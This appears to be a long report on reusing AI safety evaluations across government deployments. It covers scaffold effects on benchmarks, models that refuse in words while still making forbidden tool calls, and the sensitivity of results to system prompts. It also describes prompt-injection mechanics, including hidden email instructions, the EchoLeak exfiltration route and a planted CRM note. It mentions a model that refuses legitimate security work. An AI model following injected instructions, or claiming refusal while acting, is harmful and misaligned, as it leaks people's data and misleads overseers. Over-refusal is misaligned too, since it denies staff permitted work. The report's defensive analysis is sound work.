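| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

The pooled result is somewhat reassuring for an agency that wants to add a critic, but the agency's own model may do a few points better or worse. Opus 4.6 lost the most under map-reduce even though it had the second-highest direct score.

### How the workers lost the answer options

Three of the four tests are multiple-choice. When the map-reduce scaffold split a question, it usually omitted the answer options. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found options in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in no more than five of the inputs to any one worker. The last call still received the whole question with its options, along with answers that the workers had usually produced without those options.

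Many of the bias questions ask which of two people did something when the passage doesn't give enough information to tell, so the correct option is "unknown". A worker that isn't shown this option may name one of the two people, and its answer can then influence the final choice. On these questions, DeepSeek's rate of biased answers rose from 2.7 percent to 28.9 percent under map-reduce.

To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every worker's instructions and reran 200 bias and truthfulness questions on five models. Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers directly and 157 through map-reduce. With the options restored, it gave 186, about 90 percent of the loss recovered. Restoring the options recovered 40 percent of the loss for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. Lost options therefore seem to explain most of the drop for some models but not for others. The new instructions also told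 workers to take the options into account, so the recovery doesn't measure the effect of the missing options alone.

The 7.3-point drop is therefore partly an effect of how the tests measure safety. An assistant that drafts letters has no answer options to lose, so an agency that adds map-reduce to it should not expect that exact drop. The chatbot that labels disability claims does have answer options. If a scaffold split a long claim among workers and dropped the label "needs more evidence", the workers might decide claims they should have set aside, which would harm claimants.

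Scaffolds with the same name can also pass on different information. The map-reduce chain in LangChain, a software toolkit for building AI agents, lets workers see the original question. In Gringras's version, every worker received the general instructions, and only the details of the question were lost. On 50 bias questions, DeepSeek's score fell 4 points with LangChain's chain and 28 with Gringras's. The sample is small, but an official who reads "map-reduce" in an authorization package should still find out what each worker receives. In a case-handling system, a missing detail could be a note that a court has barred the agency from disclosing someone's address.

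### The answer format

The answer format affected scores even when no scaffold split the question. Gringras gave five of the models 220 questions, each with and without answer options. Without options, the share of safe answers rose from 94 to 99 percent on bias, from 79 to 85 percent on truthfulness and from 34 to 53 percent on sycophancy. On a general knowledge test unrelated to safety, the share of correct answers fell from 85 to 76 percent.

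The format can also change which model looks best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.6 by 57 percent to 42 percent when both chose from options, but Opus won by 75 percent to 60 percent when they wrote their own answers.

These gaps do not show that the models became safer without options, because the two formats were scored differently. A program read off the chosen letter in multiple-choice answers, while another AI model judged the written ones, so the difference includes any leniency in the judge. Gringras also found that detecting refusals by keyword search instead of with an AI judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. An agency that compares a vendor's score with its own should therefore check that both scores came from the same format and scoring method before it attributes any difference to the scaffold.

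### What the averages hide

Individual models can change a lot in opposite directions even when their average barely changes. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points. On the same questions, the rate of resisting the user's opinion fell 16.8 points for Opus 4.6 (from 49.0 to 32.2 percent) and rose 18.8 points for Llama 4 (from 11.0 to 29.8 percent).

Gringras suggests a possible reason. When Opus split a question, about half of its sets of sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with a quarter of Llama's. Models gave more sycophantic answers when the sub-questions contained these details. Gringras explored this pattern only after seeing the results, so it may not be the cause.

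The critic's small average effect also combines gains and losses. The critic raised the truthfulness score from 83.5 to 87.6 percent but lowered accuracy from 84.9 to 67.9 percent on bias questions whose passage states the answer. A later experiment suggests that looking hard for bias can make models too cautious. When Gringras told models to review their answers strictly for bias, the share of "unknown" answers to these questions rose from 9.4 to 31.6 percent. With a similar critic, an agency's assistant might make fewer unfair guesses but more often tell caseworkers that a file lacks information it contains.

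A system's mistakes can change even when its score doesn't. On a control test of facts about AI, map-reduce changed whether the answer was right for 30.9 percent of the questions, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out. If the same happened with letters, the error rate would stay about the same, but the errors would occur in different kinds of letter. Editors who had learned where the old assistant went wrong would then check the wrong letters for errors.

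Gringras's results have other limits for an agency. The reasoning loop could not search the web or any other outside source, so its small effect is weak evidence about a loop with access to files and email. The tests also measure what models answer, not whether they take harmful actions. Gringras built much of the test software with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Excluding Opus from the analysis shrinks the map-reduce drop to 5.6 points.

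### Refusing in words while calling a tool

Once a model has tools, its written answer is only part of what it does. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, scored a model's words and tool calls separately within the same run. They analysed 17,420 runs from six frontier models with mock tools in six fields, including finance, law, education and pharmaceuticals. Most of the requests were for data that the model should not have retrieved, and some of these used a jailbreak. The rest were legitimate requests, included to check for false alarms.

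A program checked whether the model had attempted any action on a list of forbidden tool calls, and an attempt counted even if other software blocked it. The model's words passed if its final message contained a refusal and none of the personal data that the researchers had planted. Cartagena and Teixeira call a run a "GAP" case if its words passed but the model had attempted a forbidden call. They count a run as a leak if the model attempted a forbidden call and its final message contained planted data.

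In the second agency's system, a GAP case might start when a caseworker asks the assistant to send a claimant's medical file to a landlord. The assistant opens the file, emails it, and then writes that it cannot share medical records. A supervisor who reads only the conversation would see a proper refusal.

Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 GAP cases even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorized and to refuse requests that seemed to violate privacy rules. These made up about 5 percent of the roughly 4,500 runs that paired this prompt with an improper request, and every model produced some. Almost half the cases came from the legal field, where mentions of privilege and confidentiality often led the model to refuse in words but did not stop it from making the tool call.

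Some of these cases are less serious than the landlord example. A model may look up a record and then refuse to share it. The researchers still count the lookup as a violation because the query has already reached the data. At the second agency, the assistant would have opened a file without permission, even if nobody outside the agency learned anything.

Under a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs but attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79 percent). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 7 percent.

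Claude's advantage came mainly from using tools less. Under a neutral system prompt, it made no tool calls in 74 percent of runs, and those runs automatically counted as safe. Among runs with at least one tool call, only 11 to 24 percent had no forbidden calls, depending on the model. An agency that needs its assistant to open files all day would get little protection from a model that scored well by rarely using tools.

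Software outside the model gave more dependable protection. When Cartagena and Teixeira blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' output, the models still attempted forbidden calls about as often, but the share of runs that leaked personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points under the neutral prompt, depending on the model. Evidence that software blocks a call is therefore more useful to a second agency than a record of refusals, provided the agency applies the same blocking rules to the same tools.

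### The same request with and without tools

Safety tests often cover only chat, so an official may rely on a high refusal rate measured without tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how well refusals in chat predict a model's behavior when it has tools. The study used 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and presented each request in plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus pressure to comply. Twenty fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe. For example, a call broke the rules if it left a required approval blank or filled it with "skip_approval".

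Their main measure, "conditioned divergence", covers only the harmful requests that a model refused in chat:

**D = U ÷ R**

R is the number of harmful requests the model refused in chat, and U is the number of those requests that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and ordinary wording, about 150 of those 289 led to unsafe calls, so D was 150 ÷ 289, or 52 percent. Across the five models, D ranged from 10 to 52 percent.

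The table also includes the requests that each model did not refuse in chat. Its counts are approximate because they are derived from the rates that Gupta and colleagues published.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Not refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 289 | 150 (52%) | 95 | 59 (62%) |
| Mistral-7B | 167 | 48 (29%) | 217 | 88 (41%) |
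| Llama-3.1-70B | 292 | 67 (23%) | 92 | 44 (48%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 243 | 32 (13%) | 141 | 34 (24%) |
| Command R 7B | 256 | 25 (10%) | 128 | 18 (14%) |

Every model was less likely to make unsafe calls on requests it refused in chat than on other requests. Chat refusals therefore help predict unsafe calls, but how much they help depends on the model. Llama's rate of unsafe calls was about half as high on the requests it refused, while Qwen's was 52 percent, compared with 62 percent on the others. Both models refused about three-quarters of harmful requests in chat, so an official who knew only those refusal rates could not detect this difference.

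D counts changes in only one direction, so it does not show whether adding tools made a model more dangerous overall. Command R, for example, failed to refuse 128 harmful requests in chat but made only 43 unsafe calls with tools. A model that answers inconsistently might also refuse a request once and comply the next time, even with the same tools. Some of the divergence could be such noise, although that seems unlikely to account for a figure as high as Qwen's.

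The wording of the prompts changed along with the tools. The chat prompts contained no mention of tools, while the other versions included instructions to use particular ones. Gupta and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the divergence came from having tools and how much from the new wording. In practice the two often change together, since people who know an assistant can send email will ask it to. The comparison still describes what an agency might see.

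The five models were also small to mid-sized, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and anyone can download them. Frontier models may do better, but size alone did not predict the result. The 70-billion-parameter Llama diverged more than twice as often as the much smaller Command R.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which tested more capable models that accept images as well as text, found a smaller effect in the same direction. On all three of its tests, every model failed more often to refuse harmful requests when it used tools. The average failure rate rose from 22.1 to 26.3 percent for proprietary models and from 40.7 to 47.7 percent for open ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate without tools, 13.6 percent, which rose to 18.1 percent with them. These are changes in the overall failure rate, so they are not comparable with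 the 10 to 52 percent that Gupta and colleagues found.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause in the models' internal activity. They found a signal that separates harmful from harmless requests and appears to be connected with refusal. The signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call in all five. But restoring it to its chat level eliminated only 13 to 34 percent of unsafe calls in four of the models. It eliminated 90 percent in Gemma, almost entirely because the model stopped calling tools. The signal might help an agency's vendor detect risky calls, but strengthening it would not reliably prevent them.

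### When refusal training carries over

Developers train models to refuse largely by rewarding good written answers. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found that this training sometimes carries over to tool calls, so evidence about it can have some value for a system with tools.

In one study, seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters received 296 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, and a tool for fetching web pages. Each request included the address of a page that would help carry it out. In 33.6 percent of the cases where a model fetched the page, it also refused the request in its text in the same turn. This matches what Cartagena and Teixeira saw in larger models.

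Nawal and colleagues then trained each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the training examples contained a tool call. The rate at which models fetched pages for new harmful requests fell by 61.5 percentage points for Mistral-Nemo, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 19.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. All three still fetched the page for at least 94.9 percent of harmless requests, so they had not simply stopped using the tool.

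Of the other four models, one became noticeably less willing to use the tool for harmless requests, two stopped using it for them altogether, and one repeated fragments of tool calls. The researchers trained each model only once, with a single recipe, so another attempt might turn out differently. Still, the three successes suggest that training on words can affect actions. Good refusal training gives an agency some reason for optimism about tool calls, but the agency cannot infer from the training alone that its own model will behave as those three did.

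A model that rarely uses a tool can still be unsafe. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8 percent of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, so it would have ranked as the safest in a test that counted only tool calls. But it often gave a harmful answer without fetching the page, and 67 percent of its responses were harmful in total.

The tool in this study could only read pages, and fetching a page can be legitimate even when the request is harmful, for example to moderate the page's content. The results are therefore better evidence of whether a model's words match its tool calls than of how much damage those calls would do. Hostile instructions within a page are a separate problem.

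### How much depends on the system prompt

An agency can change a system prompt in a few minutes, and many would consider the change minor. Cartagena and Teixeira tested three versions of a system prompt. The neutral version told the model to use its tools to help with the request. Another added the instructions about authorization and privacy, and the third told the model to call tools first and use them proactively. The table covers runs with improper requests and shows the percentage in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

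| Model | Neutral | Safety instructions | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |

The gap between a model's best and worst prompt ranged from 21 points for Claude to 57 for GPT-5.2. Suppose a vendor tested GPT-5.2 with the safety instructions and reported a score of 73 percent. If the second agency replaced those instructions with "Find the relevant file and propose a reply", the vendor's figure would no longer apply. The score might be closer to 31 or 16 percent, and the agency would have to test its own wording to find out.

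DeepSeek's results show why an agency should test the effect of wording instead of guessing it. Encouraging the model to use tools raised its score from 21 to 50 percent, mainly because it made fewer tool calls, and nobody has explained why it made fewer.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar benefit from safety instructions. Gemma made unsafe tool calls on 25 percent of the requests it had refused in chat when given a neutral prompt, but on only 3 percent when given safety instructions. The rate fell from 37 to 11 percent for Llama and from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen, though an agency could hardly rely on a model with a rate as high as Qwen's.

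The wording of instructions inside a scaffold can also change accuracy. Gringras ran the same chain of four calls with different instructions for reviewing bias. Mild instructions changed each model's accuracy on bias questions by less than 4 points. Strict instructions cut Mistral's accuracy from 88.7 to 66.7 percent, but Opus's only from 96.3 to 94.0. A scaffold diagram in an authorization package would not show which version was used.

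Newer models still depend on their system prompts. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, which gives the results of safety tests, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its chat service, than through the programming interface without a system prompt. Claude.ai adds safety instructions that customers who build their own tools do not automatically get.

The difference matters more when a developer uses the prompt to fix a weakness. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had become worse in some ways at responding to people who discussed suicide and self-harm, and had room to improve in some areas of child safety. The company had largely dealt with these problems by updating the claude.ai system prompt, and was working to fix them in the training of future models. An agency that used the model through the API with its own instructions would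 have had the weaknesses without the fix. This could matter a great deal for an office that writes to people in financial trouble.

Without a system prompt, a newer model is not always safer than earlier ones. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although the claude.ai prompt again improved the results.

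Anthropic also tests agents separately from chat, and the two sets of results can change differently between models. In its general safety tests, Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 5 comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6. In cybersecurity tests using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones. An organization that looked only at the general results would have missed both changes, and the extra refusals might have stopped its security staff from doing their work.

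These cards come from one company, and the results here do not show how often its current models refuse in words while making a forbidden call. The models in the five studies are older or smaller, so their exact rates are poor estimates for a system an agency would buy today. An agency can measure the rate on its own system by logging every tool call and comparing the log with the written replies. Cartagena and Teixeira spent only about $120 on model fees for their whole experiment, but an agency would also need staff time to write realistic requests and decide which calls to forbid.

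## When the system gains access to sensitive data and outside content

A caseworker's proper request can set off a data breach if the assistant reads a message from an attacker. At the second agency, anyone who knows the public email address can send such a message. A model's record of refusing improper requests from staff is weak evidence that it will resist this attack, because the harmful instruction comes from someone with no authority to instruct the assistant.

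### How prompt injection works

Anthropic illustrates prompt injection with an email containing hidden text that tells an assistant to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant reads the hidden text and may forward the messages as if the user had asked it to. The attacker does not need an account and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

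The weakness arises because a language model receives the system prompt, the user's request and the email as one long sequence, whereas a database program can keep its commands separate from the data it works on. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes the software developer Simon Willison, who explains that models cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from. Developers train models to ignore instructions in emails and web pages, which makes attacks less likely to work but does not rule them out. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

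A hostile instruction could also reach the first agency's assistant, for example in a letter that an employee pastes in with their notes. The assistant might then write a strange draft, which the editor would see. But the assistant has no access to case files and cannot send anything. The same model can therefore be an acceptable security risk at the first agency and an unacceptable one at the second, even though it is equally vulnerable to hostile instructions at both.

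### Three kinds of access

Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker may be able to steal data when an assistant can access private data, is exposed to content an attacker could have written, and can communicate externally. The table below widens the third condition to include other actions, such as changing a booking.

| Access | Example | What an outsider's hostile instruction could do |
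|---|---|---|
| Private data | Answers managers' questions from staff records | Nothing, because it has no way in |
| Outside content | Summarizes public comments on a draft rule | Distort the summary |
| Sending or acting | Sends reminders from a fixed timetable | Nothing, because it has no way in |
| Private data and sending | Emails payslips from the payroll system | Nothing, though an ordinary mistake could still expose a payslip |
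| Private data and outside content | Reads case files and incoming email, and drafts a reply on screen | Put false statements or another person's details in the draft |
| Outside content and acting | Books appointments from a public web form | Cancel other people's appointments |
| All three | Reads case files and incoming email, and sends replies | Send private records to the attacker |

Willison's combination describes what makes data theft possible. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service doesn't need every part of it, as the appointments example shows. If the assistant can read files and email but can't send anything, an attacker needs a caseworker to send the assistant's draft, so the protection depends on how carefully caseworkers read drafts before sending them.

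The kinds of access are easy to miscount. Connecting a case database gives the assistant private data, but it also exposes the assistant to outside content, because many of the files contain letters and attachments from claimants. Ways of sending information can be even harder to notice. If the assistant's display automatically loads an image from a web address in the model's answer, the request for that image can carry information to whoever runs the server at that address, even if the assistant has no email tool.

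An agency can also build up the full combination one approval at a time, without ever deciding to. Suppose its security staff approve access to case files in March, incoming email in June and automatic replies in September. Many other offices already use the automatic reply tool safely. A reviewer who looked only at that tool would miss that adding it to the earlier approvals completes the combination.

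### Attack rates in different settings

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 compares several models in coding, browsing and "computer use", in which the model operates a graphical interface as a person would. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the model followed the attacker's instruction, first without and then with extra safeguards. The safeguards in all three settings include probes that inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In browsing, they also include a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

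| Setting | Attempts | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.9% → 12.8% | 90.9% → 18.2% | 19.5% → 15.8% |
| Computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% → 0.07% | 0.18% → 0.18% | 2.25% → 1.46% |
| Browsing | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% → 0% | 2.09% → 0% | 0.28% → 0% |

Without extra safeguards, Opus 5 followed the attacker's instruction in 91 percent of coding attempts but in less than 0.2 percent of computer-use attempts. Sonnet 5 was the hardest of the three models to attack in coding and browsing, but the easiest in computer use. An agency that chose a model for computer use by its coding score could therefore pick the most vulnerable of the three.

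The tests used different attackers as well as different settings. For coding, the security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios that it then used for the test. An earlier version of that attacker had succeeded against Opus 5 in only 2.7 percent of attempts on those scenarios, so much of the gap between coding and computer use may come from the strength of the attacker. Anthropic treats the coding result as a stress test, since real attackers usually do not know the target system and risk detection each time they try. The browsing attacks were ones that had worked on an older model, so the zero success rate there is weaker evidence about an attacker who adapts to the new one.

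Fable 5.1's coding score also partly reflects another model's responses. Anthropic's filters for cybersecurity requests sent about 64 percent of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and attacks succeeded only on that model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests without a successful attack, although the filters may have left it the weaker attacks. An official who knows only the name of the model on the contract therefore can't tell which model will process a hostile email.

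The settings rank differently in another test in the same card. Gray Swan created this benchmark with government AI institutes and model developers, using attacks from public competitions. With up to 15 attempts and no safeguards specific to prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1 percent of computer-use cases, 0.3 percent of coding cases and none of the cases involving other tools. Computer use was also the weaker setting for the older Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against that model in a restricted coding environment failed, while in computer use the attacker had a 78.6 percent chance of at least one success within 200 attempts, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. An agency therefore can't conclude from one test that coding is safe and computer use dangerous, or the reverse.

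Scores go out of date even when the model stays the same. The Decoder reports an original result of 2.0 percent for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark after 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8 percent on a version of the benchmark with more scenarios and attacks. The test set-up may also have changed, so the new attacks might not explain the whole increase.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 test of newer models, is closer to office work. It plants attacks in long tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. At five attempts, the success rate was 2.4 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 10.0 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4 percent for Grok 4.5. The margins of error for Astra and Fable overlap, so their order is uncertain. PromptArmor is a security vendor with a commercial interest in showing that attacks work, but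 the range suggests that model choice matters a great deal when other protections are equal.

Opus 5 also scored 10.0 percent in this test. Its published rates range from zero in browsing with safeguards to 91 percent in coding without them. A single "prompt injection rate" in an authorization package is of little use to a second agency unless the package also gives the setting, attacker, number of attempts and safeguards.

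### One attempt and many attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be:

**P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

Here p is the chance that one attempt works and k is the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on an older model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. The formula predicts 38 percent for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99 percent for a hundred, which is much too high.

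The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose attacks work half the time in 10 of 100 scenarios and never in the other 90. One attempt at each scenario would succeed 5 percent of the time on average. After ten attempts at each, the attacker would almost certainly have broken into all 10 of the weak ones, and further attempts would gain nothing. An agency needs to know whether its system resembles the 10 or the 90, which it can't learn from an average.

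Reports can also count either successful attempts or scenarios with at least one success, and safeguards may look much better on one count than on the other. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, probes cut the attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 57 to 13 percent of attempts. But the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40. With the probes in place, a determined attacker would have had to work longer but would still have succeeded in most scenarios.

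For the second agency, the single-attempt rate is a better measure of the risk from one hostile email sent to many organizations at once, while the repeated-attempt rate is better for someone who wants a particular person's file and can write every day. If the agency notices failed attempts and blocks the sender, the attacker gets fewer tries.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search a worker's email and files to answer questions. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw, later named EchoLeak, that combined all three kinds of access. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how an attacker with no account could extract data by sending a single crafted email, without the victim clicking anything. Copilot could retrieve the attacker's email along with private material while answering an ordinary question.

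Microsoft already had controls against this kind of attack, but EchoLeak got past both the classifier that looks for injected instructions and the filter that removes links. The attacker did not need to break encryption or sign in, because Copilot was already allowed to read the data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack could reach any data in Copilot's context, meaning the material available to it for its answer. Restricting what Copilot could read would therefore have limited the loss, though the loss could still have been serious for a senior official with wide access.

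Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025, and customers did not have to install anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports a severity score of 9.3 and no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously. The case is therefore evidence that an enterprise assistant's defenses could fail, but not that anyone stole data. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* notes that the default settings left users open to the attack. An organization could have used those settings, passed a review of its accounts and encryption, and still been vulnerable.

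The EchoLeak fix closed one route, but assistants can still combine the same kinds of access. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called EchoLeak an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which the assistant puts private data into a web address that leads to the attacker's server.

A more recent test by the security company Reco found a related problem in a customer-records assistant running Anthropic's Fable model. The testers planted a false internal note in a sales record. The system prompt told the model to treat such text only as data, but the model followed the note and looked up another company's deals, which the user had not asked about. Its tools allowed that search. The test was a vendor's demonstration and gives no failure rate, but it shows that a clear instruction in the system prompt does not reliably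 stop a model from following planted text.

### Which controls carry over

DoD notes that in some AI systems the model can inherit security controls from the infrastructure it runs on. The second agency can inherit many controls this way, but they give little protection against a hostile email.

| Control | Does it carry over? | Effect on a hostile email |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption of stored files | Yes, on the same hosting | Little, because the assistant reads the decrypted text |
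| Account management | Mostly, once the agency connects its own accounts | Little, because the attacker never signs in |
| Logging | The recording function does | Helps investigators afterwards, if the log separates what the user asked for from what the model did |
| Permissions | No, because they depend on the new files and tools | Limit which records the attacker can reach |
| Information-flow rules | No, because they depend on the new destinations | Limit where records can go |
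| Approval of actions | No, because it depends on the new tasks and staff | Stops a bad message if the approver notices it |

Encryption and account management are still necessary because without them an attacker could bypass the model and take the files directly. But a second official can't treat a long list of inherited controls as progress on prompt injection. The controls in the last three rows needed almost no work in the drafting tool, but they become the main protection once the assistant can read files and send email.

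Each of these three controls also has to cover gaps in the other two. A caseworker may reasonably have permission to read a medical report and to email a landlord, but an information-flow rule has to prevent the assistant from sending the report to the landlord.

### Whether strict permissions are enough

A security engineer could reply that the model's behaviour doesn't matter if software outside it enforces strict permissions. Suppose the software lets the assistant open only the case on the caseworker's screen and write only to the address recorded for that case. If an attacker sends an email telling the assistant to hand over a thousand other files, the software blocks access to all of them, even if the model tries to comply. The risk of that harm is therefore the same whether the model follows injected instructions 1 percent or 90 percent of the time.

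This is a good argument, and it has a practical use. The authorizing official can start by assuming that an attacker completely controls the model, then work out the worst outcome its permitted actions would allow. If the agency can accept that outcome, it can tolerate a model that is fairly easy to fool, but even the best rates in the published tests are poor reassurance if the outcome is the loss of 40,000 medical files.

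The argument is weaker where a harmful action looks the same as the assistant's normal work. Suppose a claimant's case file contains a former partner's new address, which the claimant must not learn. If the claimant hides an instruction in an email and the assistant responds by including the address in its reply, it has broken none of its permissions, because it opened the right case and wrote to the right person. The agency could hide the address field from the assistant, but the same address may appear in a scanned letter. Whether the address is disclosed then depends on the model's behaviour and on anyone who reads the reply before it goes out.

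Rules about where a system may send data can fail too. VentureBeat describes a case in which data left through a web domain on the approved list. Approving a domain is safe only if an attacker can't collect information there, which is hard to establish for a large file-sharing or messaging service that anyone can join.

Human approval helps with some of these cases, depending on what the approver sees. A supervisor has a fair chance of noticing someone else's address when shown the full reply, the recipient and the attachments, but almost no chance when shown only a button to approve sending. Even a careful approver may miss a plausible false statement, such as a wrong appeal deadline that an attacker planted.

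Strict permissions also make the assistant less useful, so staff may press for looser ones. Caseworkers might reasonably want it to search for related claims from the same household. If an administrator responds by giving it access to the whole database, an attack could affect every file instead of just one, and the agency needs much stronger evidence about how the model handles hostile text.

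## Choosing what to re-test and how much

Giving an assistant access to a whole database weakens some of the old findings but leaves others, such as those on encryption, intact. The agency has to work out what each finding depended on to determine which ones are still valid.

### Claims and their conditions

The comparison takes four steps:

1. Write each claim in the old package as a sentence that could turn out to be false.
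2. Next to it, write the conditions under which the testers found it true, such as the model version, system prompt, data, tools, users and human review.
3. Mark each condition as unchanged, changed or unknown in the new deployment.
4. Reuse the evidence, run a targeted re-test (a test of only those claims whose conditions changed), or start again.

Suppose a regional benefits office wants to use the drafting assistant for the same kinds of letter as the first agency. The model, system prompt and hosting stay the same, and the assistant still has no tools. But the office handles more unusual cases, sends some letters in Spanish, and has only enough editors to read one draft in five.

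| Claim in the old package | Conditions it depends on | What changed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor encrypts stored text | Hosting and settings | Nothing | Reuse |
| Fewer than 0.1% of English drafts name the wrong person | Model, prompt, mix of cases | Mix of cases | Reuse the results by case type; test more unusual cases |
| Drafts are accurate and easy to understand | Model, prompt, English letters | Some letters are in Spanish | Reuse for English; start again for Spanish |
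| Editors catch most errors before a letter goes out | An editor reads every draft | Editors read one in five | Start again |

The office needs a targeted re-test if a condition changed but the old claim and test method still make sense. It has to start the evaluation again if the old test measured something other than what the office now needs to know. For example, the first agency's record of corrected errors cannot show what happens to the four out of five drafts that nobody reads.

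If a condition of the original test is unknown, it should count as changed until someone finds out what it was, which sometimes takes only one email to the original testers. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a method for approving AI agents in which every test requirement states the claim, test method, pass mark, population, workload, version and treatment of uncertainty. A second official can check a report with those details in an afternoon. If they are missing, reconstructing them may take longer than repeating the test.

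In one example, a fictional bank has an assistant that explains bills and arranges payments. If the bank adds a new source of bills, it has to repeat its checks on injected instructions, privacy, the supplier and the quality of answers. It can reuse its evidence on payment approvals if the route a payment takes stays the same. Cuneo and colleagues let teams reuse assessments after checking that they are still current and in scope, but require a separate authorization for each new use. Nobody has tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

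### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on June 4, 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, it veered off course, broke up and exploded, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996). It was carrying four research satellites.

The failure began in software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4. Both rockets had an inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and motion. One of its functions aligned the system before liftoff but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, which was a requirement for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. The function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded 32,767, the largest value that fits in the 16-bit format the software tried to convert it to. The error shut the unit down.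 The backup unit ran the same software and failed in the same way.

The old claim was roughly that this conversion would not fail in flight. It held as long as the rocket's early horizontal velocity stayed within Ariane 4's range. BTW Media reports that the inertial system's specification left out Ariane 5's trajectory, so checking the software against it would have revealed no conflict. Tests of the complete control system could not reveal the problem either, because they used simulated outputs instead of the real inertial units. Investigators later reproduced the failure by simulation, which suggests that testing the real unit on Ariane 5's trajectory would have caught it.

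A large program has thousands of conditions like this one, and no team could write them all down, even if this one looks obvious in hindsight. The regional office might carefully compare languages, case types and editing arrangements and still overlook that the first agency's staff pasted in two pages of notes while its own staff paste in sixty. To find the conditions that nobody thought to list, someone has to run the assembled system on realistic work from the new setting.

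### Where a safety case stops applying

Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming left the system only partly defined, so the reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* drew up their own description of a system like the one DeepMind might deploy. It has eleven components in four layers:

- the people who set tasks and can stop the system
- the software that assembles prompts, keeps memory and directs the work
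- the language model
- the controls and tools through which the model acts

DeepMind's tests covered only the language model, one of the eleven components. An official can use the same layers as a checklist when filling in the conditions for an inherited claim.

DeepMind expected its case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers objected that this limit was informal and not tied to anything measurable. They recommended stating the model version, deployment context and capability level beyond which a case no longer holds. They also recommended naming the events that should trigger a new evaluation, such as a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment or news of a new threat.

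For the regional office, a validity boundary could read: "This finding covers the March version of the model and system prompt, English letters based on up to three pages of notes, and no tools. It lapses if any of these changes or if the vendor stops identifying the model version." The last condition matters because vendor updates to a model may be outside the system owner's control, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out.

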